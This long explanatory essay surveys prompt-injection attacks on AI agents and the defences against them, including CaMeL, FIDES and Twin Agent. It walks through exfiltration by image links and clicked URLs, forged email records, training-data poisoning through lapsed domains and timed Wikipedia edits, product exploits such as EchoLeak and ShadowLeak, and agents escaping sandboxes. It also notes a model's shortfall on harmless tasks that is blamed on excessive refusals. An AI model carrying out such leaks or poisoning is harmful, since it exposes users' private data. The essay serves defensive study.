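A translator who finds "Please forward this to accounts" in a letter should translate the sentence rather than obey it or leave it out. A model that translates the sentence and one that drops it would both have a low attack success rate. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built 1,168 examples that distinguish the two. In one, the model must list the universities in a document, and a planted sentence asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the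 sentence answers "California", one that treats it as part of the document includes Stanford in the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

Hermon and colleagues define security as the share of examples in which the model does not obey the planted sentence, and fidelity as the share in which the model does not ignore that sentence. They tested 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting with fixed attacks, and none scored high on both. Llama 3.3 70B without a defence had the highest fidelity, 96.5%, but its security was 47.8%. With SecAlign, a form of preference training, its security rose to 99.3% and its fidelity fell to 71.0%. More reasoning before the answer raised average security by 6 to 13 percentage points and lowered fidelity by about one point.

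Which version is better depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose a share *a* of the instruction-like sentences a model reads are attacks and the rest are harmless, and suppose that only obeying an attack or dropping a harmless sentence costs anything. With these figures, the two versions of Llama cost the same when

$$\frac{\text{cost of obeying an attack}}{\text{cost of dropping a harmless sentence}} = \frac{0.255}{0.515}\times\frac{1-a}{a}$$

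The fractions are the differences between the two versions in how often they ignore planted sentences and how often they obey them. If one such sentence in a thousand is an attack, the defended version is the better choice only when obeying an attack does at least about 500 times as much harm as losing a harmless sentence. That may well be true of an assistant that can send invoices to strangers, but it probably isn't true of one that only translates letters.

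SecPO may have the same drawback, since it trains the model to give the answer it would give if the planted text were absent. Chen and colleagues measured task completion but not fidelity in this sense. They also found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the harmless tasks in one agent benchmark, compared with 83% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They attribute much of the shortfall to excessive refusals.

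*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, found that most benchmarks specify the whole task in the user's request, so a defence that makes the agent ignore everything else can score well. Wang and colleagues wrote tasks in which the agent has to act on what it finds, such as settings in a configuration file, and tested eight defences on them. None combined strong protection, good task completion and speed, and some used up to three times as much computation as an undefended agent.

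### False data instead of a false instruction

All of these defences try to stop a model from treating data as an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that contains no instruction. Suppose an employee asks the trading firm's assistant to send the latest invoices to the address that Anna from accounts gave in her email. The mail software passes the inbox to the model as a list of records, each with a sender, a subject and a body. A stranger has sent an email whose body imitates the end of one record and the start of another, with Anna as the sender and the stranger's address in the text. The model may read this as a second email from Anna and send the invoices to the stranger while trying to do what the employee asked.

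The attack resembles SQL injection, which conventional software can reliably prevent. A program can mark any special characters in the letter as ordinary text, and a conventional parser will then never treat them as the boundary of a record. Choi and colleagues found that language models often treat them as a boundary anyway, because they infer where a record ends from how the text looks. Even boundary marks that a parser would reject as invalid could mislead the models.

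Across six models, the attack succeeded in 31% to 43% of tests with records in JSON, a common data format, and in 33% to 100% of tests with web-page data. Against defences built for agents, ordinary planted instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while false data succeeded 50% of the time in the worst case. A defence can therefore stop nearly all planted instructions and still leave the agent open to the same harm.

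Choi and colleagues conclude that agents need to separate trusted data from untrusted data, and instructions from data. The trading firm's mail software already tracks who sent each message, so it could look up Anna's address in its own records instead of relying on the model to identify the sender. This would not help if Anna herself had passed on a stranger's lie, which can also fool a careful human assistant.

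## Experiments that limit what a model's output can do

If the trading firm's mail software looks up Anna's address in its own records, it no longer matters which address the model picked out of the inbox. A check like this acts on the model's output, which is only text until another program uses it. That handoff is a security boundary, much like the point where a web shop passes a visitor's name to its database.

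A model's output can do harm in several ways. If a program runs the output as code or pastes it into a database query, anyone who can influence the model gets the same power as someone who exploits SQL injection. If a chat window displays the output, data can leak through an image's web address. Many chat windows load images automatically, so if the address contains a customer's name, the request for the image sends that name to whoever runs the server. A link can leak data the same way once the user clicks on it. A tool call can do harm more directly, because the software carries it out with the user's authority.

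Conventional defenses still work when a model outputs code or web pages. The program that receives the output treats it as untrusted input, runs code only in isolation and loads images only from known servers. Tool calls are harder to restrict because an email assistant, for example, has to be able to send email to be useful.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for spotting dangerous agents. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads text an attacker could have written, and can send data out. The trading firm's assistant meets all three conditions. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three, because he doesn't trust filters to make the combination safe. He points out that a product catching 95% of attacks would fail by the standards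 of web security.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, broadens the last condition to include any change the agent can make, such as deleting a file or paying a bill. This covers attackers who want to cause damage rather than receive data. The rule allows an agent to meet at most two of the conditions within one session unless a person supervises it. Neither rule prevents an assistant that can only read letters and answer its own user from giving that user a false answer.

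Willison argues that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest condition to remove. OpenAI did this with Lockdown Mode, which became available for ChatGPT in June 2026 and limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI warns that injected text can still reach the model and make its answers less accurate.

It's also easy to overlook a way for data to leak. Anthropic let its Claude chatbot open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul exploited the rule allowing those links. Paul built a site that got Claude to spell out the user's name by following one link per letter. Each choice among 26 links carries about 4.7 bits of information (log₂ 26), so a few clicks were enough. Anthropic has since removed the rule.

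### A plan made before anyone reads the letter

The trading firm's assistant would be useless without outgoing mail, so the firm needs a way to allow some messages and stop others. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting the agent into a planning model, which has the tools but never reads untrusted text, and a reading model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) builds on this idea with a system called CaMeL.

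*CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends CaMeL, explains how the original system works. The planning model receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs information from an untrusted text, the interpreter uses the reading model to extract it, then stores the answer with a label recording its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the labels of everything in the call, then allows or denies the call.

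Suppose an employee asks the trading firm's assistant to send a signed contract to the address in the latest email about the Harding order. The planning model writes a program that finds the email, gets the address from it, and sends the contract there. But a stranger has just sent an email about the Harding order, containing the stranger's own address and an instruction to forward last month's invoices.

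The instruction about the invoices may confuse the reading model, but it has no further effect, because that model can't send anything and the program has no step that involves invoices. The address is more dangerous, because the program has a step that uses it. The reading model returns the stranger's address, and the interpreter labels it as coming from an outside email. If the firm's policy allows contracts to go only to addresses that come from the employee or the customer records, the policy check denies the call.

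Willison's split alone would have stopped the instruction but not the address. Choi and colleagues say most existing defences have the same gap, because they separate instructions from data but not trusted data from untrusted data.

### A false figure in an honest summary

The same employee asks the assistant to summarise the week's letters from suppliers and send the summary to the head of purchasing. One supplier has written, falsely, that a competitor is about to raise its prices by 40%. The reading model includes the claim in its summary. The policy allows the email because the employee chose the recipient, who has the right to read the letters. The firm may sign a bad contract as a result.

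The assistant worked correctly and accurately reported what the letters said. The label shows that the figure came from a supplier but not whether it is true. If the firm required every word of an outgoing email to come from a trusted source, the assistant could never summarise a letter.

Attackers may find it easier to supply false information than to plant instructions. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) cites a study of about 200,000 real résumés, which reported that made-up qualifications can work more reliably than hidden instructions. Many screening systems sort a résumé into fields before scoring it, and a false degree goes into the same field as a real one.

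### Labels in FIDES

CaMeL fixes the whole plan in advance. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step after the previous one. Every piece of data has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. When software combines two pieces of data *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both are, and its permitted readers are

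$$\text{readers}(xy) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

If Anna and Ben may read the contract, and Ben and Carla may read the price list, only Ben may read a summary of both.

Two policies then cover most cases. A tool call with serious consequences may go ahead only if its labels are trusted, and a message may go out only if all its recipients are permitted to read its contents. The second policy limits what an injection can leak, though it doesn't stop the injection itself.

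An ordinary agent with these labels soon gets stuck. Once a letter enters the model's context window, the software has to treat everything the model produces afterwards as untrusted, because the letter could have influenced it. FIDES avoids this by storing the letter's text in a variable, outside the planning model's context. It gives the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to another tool. To get a summary, the planning model can send the variable to an isolated model without tools and receive the name of another variable that holds the summary.

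FIDES can also be less strict about a message's contents than about its recipient, so that an email to a trusted address may contain untrusted text. This allows the email to include a summary, even one that has been manipulated. Costa and colleagues note that a hostile email could make the isolated model return an empty summary, and that only a stricter policy on the contents would prevent this.

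### When the next step depends on the letter

These designs work best when the user's request already determines the steps. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the data contained. If [*t*](*d*) is the set of action sequences that solve task *t* when the data is *d*, the condition is that at least one sequence belongs to all of these sets:

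$$\bigcap_{d} [t](d) \neq \varnothing$$

Forwarding the three newest emails to Anna meets this condition, because the assistant can forward them without reading them. Adding a meeting to the calendar if a sender requests one does not meet it, because someone has to read the emails to determine whether to add the meeting, so whoever wrote them influences what the assistant does.

As a compromise for such tasks, FIDES lets the isolated model read the emails and pass only a yes or no to the planning model. An attacker can still make a false meeting appear, but it would be very hard to fit an instruction to send invoices into a one-bit answer. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it. By their count, 5% of office tasks, 10% of travel tasks, and about 43% each of banking and Slack (workplace chat) tasks depended on data. Many of the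 banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

Programming is harder still, because a coding agent has to run a test, read the error and decide what to try next. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 232 bugs to fix from reports that strangers could have written. Without a defence, the agent fixed 61.2% of them. When the model with the tools could neither read the reports nor receive any message about them, it fixed none, because it had not been told what the bugs were.

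### A short hint instead of a fixed plan

Twin Agent allows a short message to pass between the models. An Explore Agent reads everything, including the bug report, but can't take any action. A Safe Agent has the tools but can't read the report. At each step, the Explore Agent looks at what the Safe Agent has done so far and may send it a hint of at most 100 characters. A detector blocks any hint that looks like an injection, and the Safe Agent's prompt contains a warning to treat hints as untrusted.

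The agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs this way, about as many as it fixed without a defence. The reports contained planted instructions to delete a file or write a secret code into one. The undefended agent followed them 97% of the time, while Twin Agent never did.

However, Twin Agent's protection differs in kind from CaMeL's. A hundred characters can hold hundreds of bits, enough for an email address and a request to send the invoices there. Hu, Jacob and colleagues assume that short injections rarely work on the strongest models and that the detector catches most of the rest. Twin Agent therefore still relies on the model, and its developers say it gives no formal guarantee.

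Hu, Jacob and colleagues also attacked the system with a method designed around its structure. An automated search first found hints that might persuade the Safe Agent, and a planted instruction then got the Explore Agent to copy one of them. The Explore Agent copied the hint every time when tested on its own, but the whole attack succeeded on only 11 of the 232 bugs (4.7%). When the researchers ran those 11 cases five more times each, the attack never succeeded, and they concluded that the defence's failures had been random. But if the attack had a 4.7% chance of succeeding on every run, it would still fail 55 times in a row about 7% of the time, so the reruns don't show that the risk is lower than 4.7%.

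### What the protection costs

The table compares each design with an undefended agent on the same model. The attacks were fixed, not adaptive.

| Design | Test and model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Successful attacks, undefended | Successful attacks, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 30.9% | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
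| Twin Agent | Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| FIDES | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 84% | 50% | 152 attacks | 0 attacks |

The CaMeL and Twin Agent figures come from Hu, Jacob and colleagues, who had an interest in the comparison. They cut CaMeL's planning attempts from ten to three to save computing, and note that its developers had reported about 35%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports a similar result from another adapted run. CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks and stopped all 629 attacks, while SecureClaw completed 59 tasks. Progent, which checks each tool call against privilege rules, also completed 59 but let through at least 20 attacks.

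The FIDES percentages are averages over AgentDojo's four settings. A basic agent under the same kind of policies completed 42% of tasks, and FIDES completed 8 percentage points more. Under AgentDojo's scoring, three attacks on FIDES succeeded, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was a real violation.

Better models recover some of the loss. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before answering, compared with 41% with GPT-4o. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that CaMeL's loss will also shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. But a better planner can't remove the loss caused by the policies, because some tasks require data flows that a policy forbids.

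*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measured the two effects separately by running CaMeL on the 16 AgentDojo banking tasks with its policies on and off. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of runs without policies and 37.5% with them. With MiMo-v2.5, the completion rate fell from 70.8% to the same 37.5%. The margins of error are wide with so few tasks, but the identical results with policies on suggest that the policies, rather than the model, limited how many runs succeeded.

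In the same experiment, much of the security came from splitting the models. In 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, an attempt to steal money fails if the user only wanted a list of recent payments. CaMeL resisted nearly all attacks with its policies off and all of them with the policies on. A score of zero on this benchmark is therefore weaker evidence for the policies than it seems, because the plan alone blocks two-thirds of the attacks.

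### Labels that go missing

A policy can protect data only if the data is labeled correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where CaMeL fails to do this. Suppose a bank balance is secret, and a program sets a public marker to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the line that changes the marker never runs, so the interpreter doesn't label the marker as secret. Anyone who reads the marker still learns that the balance is high.

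Another leak comes from CaMeL retrying failed plans. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about the secret, and the software that starts the next attempt is outside the part that tracks labels. An attacker who can repeat the process could learn the whole secret bit by bit. For example, finding a balance below one million takes about 20 yes-or-no answers, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

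Engineers can fix these like any other conventional bugs. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every operation passes labels on, and they used Lean to check a proof that the language does this correctly. The proof still assumes that developers label their data sources properly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

Garby and colleagues' own banking agent, Randori, completed 75% of runs with GPT-5.2 while its checks were on. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so this result isn't fully comparable with CaMeL's 37.5%. It also lets the planning model declare in advance that it will accept a particular piece of untrusted data, such as the contents of a bill the user wants to pay. When they removed this option, completion with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, fell from 75% to 62.5%.

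Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded, and both involved the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without the option to accept untrusted data, Randori blocks this attack but also can't pay a genuine bill from a file. The trading firm has the same problem with every invoice that arrives by email.

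### Permissions and sandboxes

Simpler limits don't require the software to track where each piece of text came from. The trading firm could give its assistant read access to one mailbox instead of all of them, or cap the payments it can make. A sandbox confines a program to certain files and network addresses, and it works the same way whether the program has a bug or a model has followed a stranger's instruction. For coding agents, Willison recommends passwords and keys that open only test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little.

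The limits have to account for what an attacker can do within them. By default, Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, could send data only to a short list of web domains, including Anthropic's own. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that hostile text could get Cowork to upload a user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Agents have also broken out of sandboxes with no attacker involved, as a later section describes.

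Permissions also can't specify what an agent is for. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) point out that an action can stay within an agent's permissions, show no sign of an attack and still be wrong for that agent. They wrote profiles of what each agent should and shouldn't do, and used them to judge more than 10,000 recorded AgentDojo runs. With a profile, the detector gave a bad run a higher suspicion score than a good one in 94.9% of random pairs, compared with 84.3% without any context about the agent. But this method relies on judging what an action means, and it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that a fixed permission does.

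### Asking a person

When the policy blocks sending the contract to a new address, the assistant can ask the employee whether to send it anyway. Many agents ask such questions before almost every action, so people get used to clicking "yes".

Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, its coding agent, in a study that Willison reported in August 2026. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic says that Claude Code's auto mode, which decides most such requests without asking the user, would have blocked 89% of the commands. Anthropic was comparing people with its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Even so, with so few refusals, user approval can't be the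 main defence.

Anthropic also commissioned a test from another company, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would be below about 0.4%, with 95% confidence. But the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and if repeated attempts at one scenario tend to end the same way, the limit is closer to 4%. Either way, the limit applies only to attacks like those in the test. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to install a second, malicious package, because installing packages is a normal part of the agent's work.

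Approval is more useful when the person knows something the software doesn't. For example, an employee can phone Anna to ask whether she has a new address. Garby and colleagues describe a similar proposal from TypeGuard's developers. The system's policies cut completed Slack tasks from 15 of 21 to 8. Many of the lost tasks needed a data flow that no secure policy would permit, and the developers suggest asking the user to confirm those cases.

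The trading firm could therefore ask people only about the few actions that a policy blocks, and show them where the doubtful address came from. That should reduce fatigue, but every tester in Anthropic's study had the same experience, so the study can't show whether people read a question more carefully when they see one a week than when they see fifty a day.

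## Attacks researchers have shown on products and datasets in use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers built their own targets. Others have examined datasets that developers were downloading and assistants that customers were using at the time.

### Buying part of a dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker can poison data that developers will collect, without having to guess which pages a developer would use.

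One attack exploits the way maintainers distribute large image datasets. Storing hundreds of millions of pictures is expensive and can raise copyright and privacy problems, so the maintainers publish a list of web addresses with a caption for each picture. Each developer then downloads the pictures from the original websites, sometimes years later. By then some owners have stopped paying for their domain names, so anyone can register those names and put different pictures at the old addresses. Developers will download the new pictures with the old captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different content at the same address.

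The table shows how much of seven datasets was on lapsed domains, and the minimum share an attacker could have taken over for $1,000.

| Dataset | Year | Pictures | On lapsed domains | Available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | 0.12% |
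| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, about 41,000 pictures, for $60 a year. That is far more than an attack needs. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of the dataset and trained an image model on it. The model mislabelled the targeted picture 60% of the time, even though they had not changed any captions.

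The researchers bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets to find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists. They logged the requests, answered each one with "not found", and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks by searching for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. In CC-3M they found one, which belonged to a domain speculator and returned advertisements. In LAION-400M they found no attack, but about 175 million pictures had changed within months and they could inspect only a few thousand of the domains involved, so they could have missed a small attack.

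The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes at all. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC-3M, began publishing hashes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool. The check stops split-view poisoning, but it also rejects pictures that a website has only resized or compressed. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched their hashes, so a developer using the check would lose 62% of the available pictures. Three datasets that came out after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

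### Edits timed for a snapshot

The other attack targets Wikipedia, which many developers use as training text. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers on its live site but publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. Volunteers remove most vandalism within minutes, but if the copying software reaches an article during those minutes, the vandalism stays in that copy permanently. The software works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour.

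They made no edits, but estimated from 18 months of editing history that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in the copy. The estimate was higher for 22 of 35 other languages, reaching 25.3% in one. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor that made a model output gibberish. At 6.5%, an attacker would need about 3,850 edits to get that many poisoned articles into the copy. Wikipedia's editing limits and bans would probably stop such a campaign, but an attacker who chose rarely watched articles would need fewer edits.

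Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimated that a one-day delay would catch 90% of malicious edits and a five-minute delay 50%. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. Neither random ordering nor a delay would stop an edit that looks acceptable to human readers.

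### The exposure in 2026

Most pretraining text comes from collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers have no trusted original to compare with their download. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examined whether an attacker could get text into Common Crawl through other people's websites. Public comment sections were a workable route, with an estimated inclusion probability of 0.15% across Common Crawl. According to the paper, this could affect more documents than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3, an open training dataset, which is 0.067%. Automated advertisements were unlikely to work.

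A page in the archive may never reach a model. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit of propaganda in Common Crawl, notes that Meta, for example, removes duplicates and filters for quality before training. Outsiders can measure what enters the archive, but they can seldom tell what a particular commercial model learned from it, because developers rarely publish what is left after filtering.

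### A web page that instructs the assistant beside it

Attacks through the context window are easier to observe, because anyone with access to a product can try one. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first systematic demonstration of indirect prompt injection on deployed assistants. One target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. The researchers hid instructions in their own web page and posed as a visitor. Bing Chat started a conversation with the visitor, asked for their name and then offered a link containing it. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker.

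Bing Chat's filter ended the conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it did not cover text from web pages, and Bing Chat followed the same kind of instructions when they came from a page. In most cases, those instructions stayed in effect for the rest of the conversation.

The results on GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as a programmer typed, were weaker. Text hidden in a comment in a software package could change Copilot's suggestions while the programmer had that package open, but it worked much less well inside larger programs. Two of the most alarming demonstrations, an email that made an assistant forward it to other people and an instruction that survived in an assistant's long-term memory, ran only on a mock-up the researchers had built around GPT-4. Greshake and colleagues gave examples rather than success rates, so their paper showed that the attack was possible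 but not how reliably it worked.

### EchoLeak

Two years later, researchers at Aim Security showed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, could leak confidential data. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, in *EchoLeak*. The untrusted text was an email that any outsider could send to an employee. Copilot could read every email and file the employee could open. When the employee later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, Copilot put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's program loaded the image without a click, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

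Microsoft had defenses against several of these steps. A classifier screened for planted instructions, so the researchers worded theirs as a request to the human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched pages from any address on request. The attack on Anthropic's Cowork in the previous section also went through one of the vendor's own approved domains.

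Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers by May, a month before the public announcement. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips such links and images from outside content, and companies can reportedly keep outside messages away from it in some situations. The missed link notation and the Teams service were conventional bugs with conventional fixes. Keeping outside mail away from the model limits the injection itself, but the trading firm's assistant has to read that mail.

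*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a data leak from Copilot that a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user had to click. EchoLeak, a later leak from the same product, required no click. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a product in use, but whether it was the first depends on whether one counts the earlier leak.

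### A code repository and a browsing agent

In May 2025 the company Invariant Labs demonstrated a similar leak through an agent connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in public or private repositories. Willison cites it in his essay on the lethal trifecta as a case where one connector meets all three conditions. The untrusted text was a problem report, which any GitHub user can post on a public repository. The agent also had its owner's access to private repositories. When the owner asked it to look at the open reports, the agent copied private information into a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could read it.

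GitHub's connector had worked as designed, and Invariant Labs said that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching the connector alone. Invariant Labs recommended limiting an agent to one repository per session. The agent could still follow instructions in a hostile report, but it would have no private repository to copy from.

An agent that browses the web can leak data by opening a page. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack that worked on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. The user had connected the agent to a Gmail account, which received an email containing instructions in lettering that a person would not see. The agent followed them. It found sensitive data in the inbox, added the data to a web address on the attacker's site, and opened that address. Because the request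 came from OpenAI's servers, the user's employer might have found no trace of it on its own network. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August. No victims are publicly known.

### A birthday in a web address

These fixes did not end leaks of this type. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, May 2026) reported one from ChatGPT. The user asked for a summary of a web page that looked harmless, but hidden text on the page sent ChatGPT to a second page, which held a jailbreak. ChatGPT then opened an address that included the user's date of birth. The researchers, who had invented the date, found it in their server's log.

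In a separate experiment, they measured how often the first step worked. An older technique, which makes the user's task look finished, succeeded in 4 of 136 attempts (3%). Their new technique, which presents the user's request and the start of the page as an example for the model to imitate, succeeded in 121 of 168 (72%).

The 72% covers only the injection. Leaking personal data also required the jailbreak to work, and Yang and colleagues demonstrated the whole chain but reported no success rate for it. The two experiments also used different versions of ChatGPT. All the prompts were in Korean, and small changes of tone affected the results. The attacker also had to guess how the user would word the request. "Summarise this page" is easy to guess, but the attack might fail if the user asked for something else.

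### Competitions

A demonstration needs only one successful attack, so it doesn't show how often attacks fail. To find that out, organisers have invited hundreds of people to attack the same models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and British and American government institutes. Participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, which included coding and operating a computer through its screen. In one scenario, an agent checks a user's email for urgent messages, and the participant has to use a marketing email to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also gave the user no sign of what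 had happened.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at times, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so the participants had not run out of working attacks by the end, although slight variations on one attack counted separately.

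The 3.2% also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack privately, read the agent's response and submit the attack for judging only if it looked promising. They submitted 67,634 attacks, and 12.8% of those succeeded.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how often real attacks succeed, not an estimate. Participants could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while a stranger writing to the trading firm would have to guess both. But a more skilled or more patient attacker could exceed these rates. A few participants accounted for a large share of the successes, and a competition among only such people would have produced higher rates.

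An earlier Gray Swan challenge, in March and April 2025, allowed direct attacks through the chat window as well as indirect ones, so its rates cover a broader range of attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) warns that OpenAI's o3 model was added late, which may have inflated its rate. Gray Swan has repeated the injection competition several times in 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan has also organised a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on the agent software that companies deploy. Such a contest would test the software's permissions and filters as well as the model.

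### The rates that developers publish

Some developers now report how often prompt injection succeeds against their models in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. On a Gray Swan benchmark that gave the attacker 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

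All these models faced the same test, so comparing them is reasonable, but Anthropic published the comparison and came out best. After the competition, Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its own models. Developers can train on those attacks, and a model trained that way could do better on a similar benchmark than against new kinds of attack.

Results for the Claude family show that comparisons between different tests are much less reliable. The figures below come from the competition, the Opus 5 card, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and, for Opus 4.6 and the browser tests, VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* and an earlier VentureBeat article. "Safeguards" are protections Anthropic adds to the model.

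| Model | Test | Rate per attempt | Rate after repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Public competition | 0.5% | – |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark with very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding tasks, no safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | – | 57.1% after 200 |
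| Opus 4.8 | Browser, no safeguards | 31.5% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 0.5% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark, as for Opus 5 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |

The attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser test without safeguards was 63 times the rate for Opus 4.5 in the first row, but the two tests used different attackers, tasks and definitions of success, so these rates don't show which model was easier to attack. Within the browser test, the rate without safeguards fell from 50.7% for an earlier model, Sonnet 4.6, to 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

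The number of attempts alone can change how models rank. Suppose one model fails 1% of the time in every scenario, while another fails 10% of the time in a tenth of the scenarios and never in the rest. A single attack succeeds 1% of the time on average against either model. After 100 independent attempts at each scenario, the attacker will have succeeded in about 63% of scenarios against the first model and 10% against the second. Real models have uneven weaknesses too. If Opus 4.5 had failed 4.7% of the time in every scenario of the Gray Swan benchmark, 100 independent attempts would have succeeded in 99% of scenarios instead of the actual 63%.

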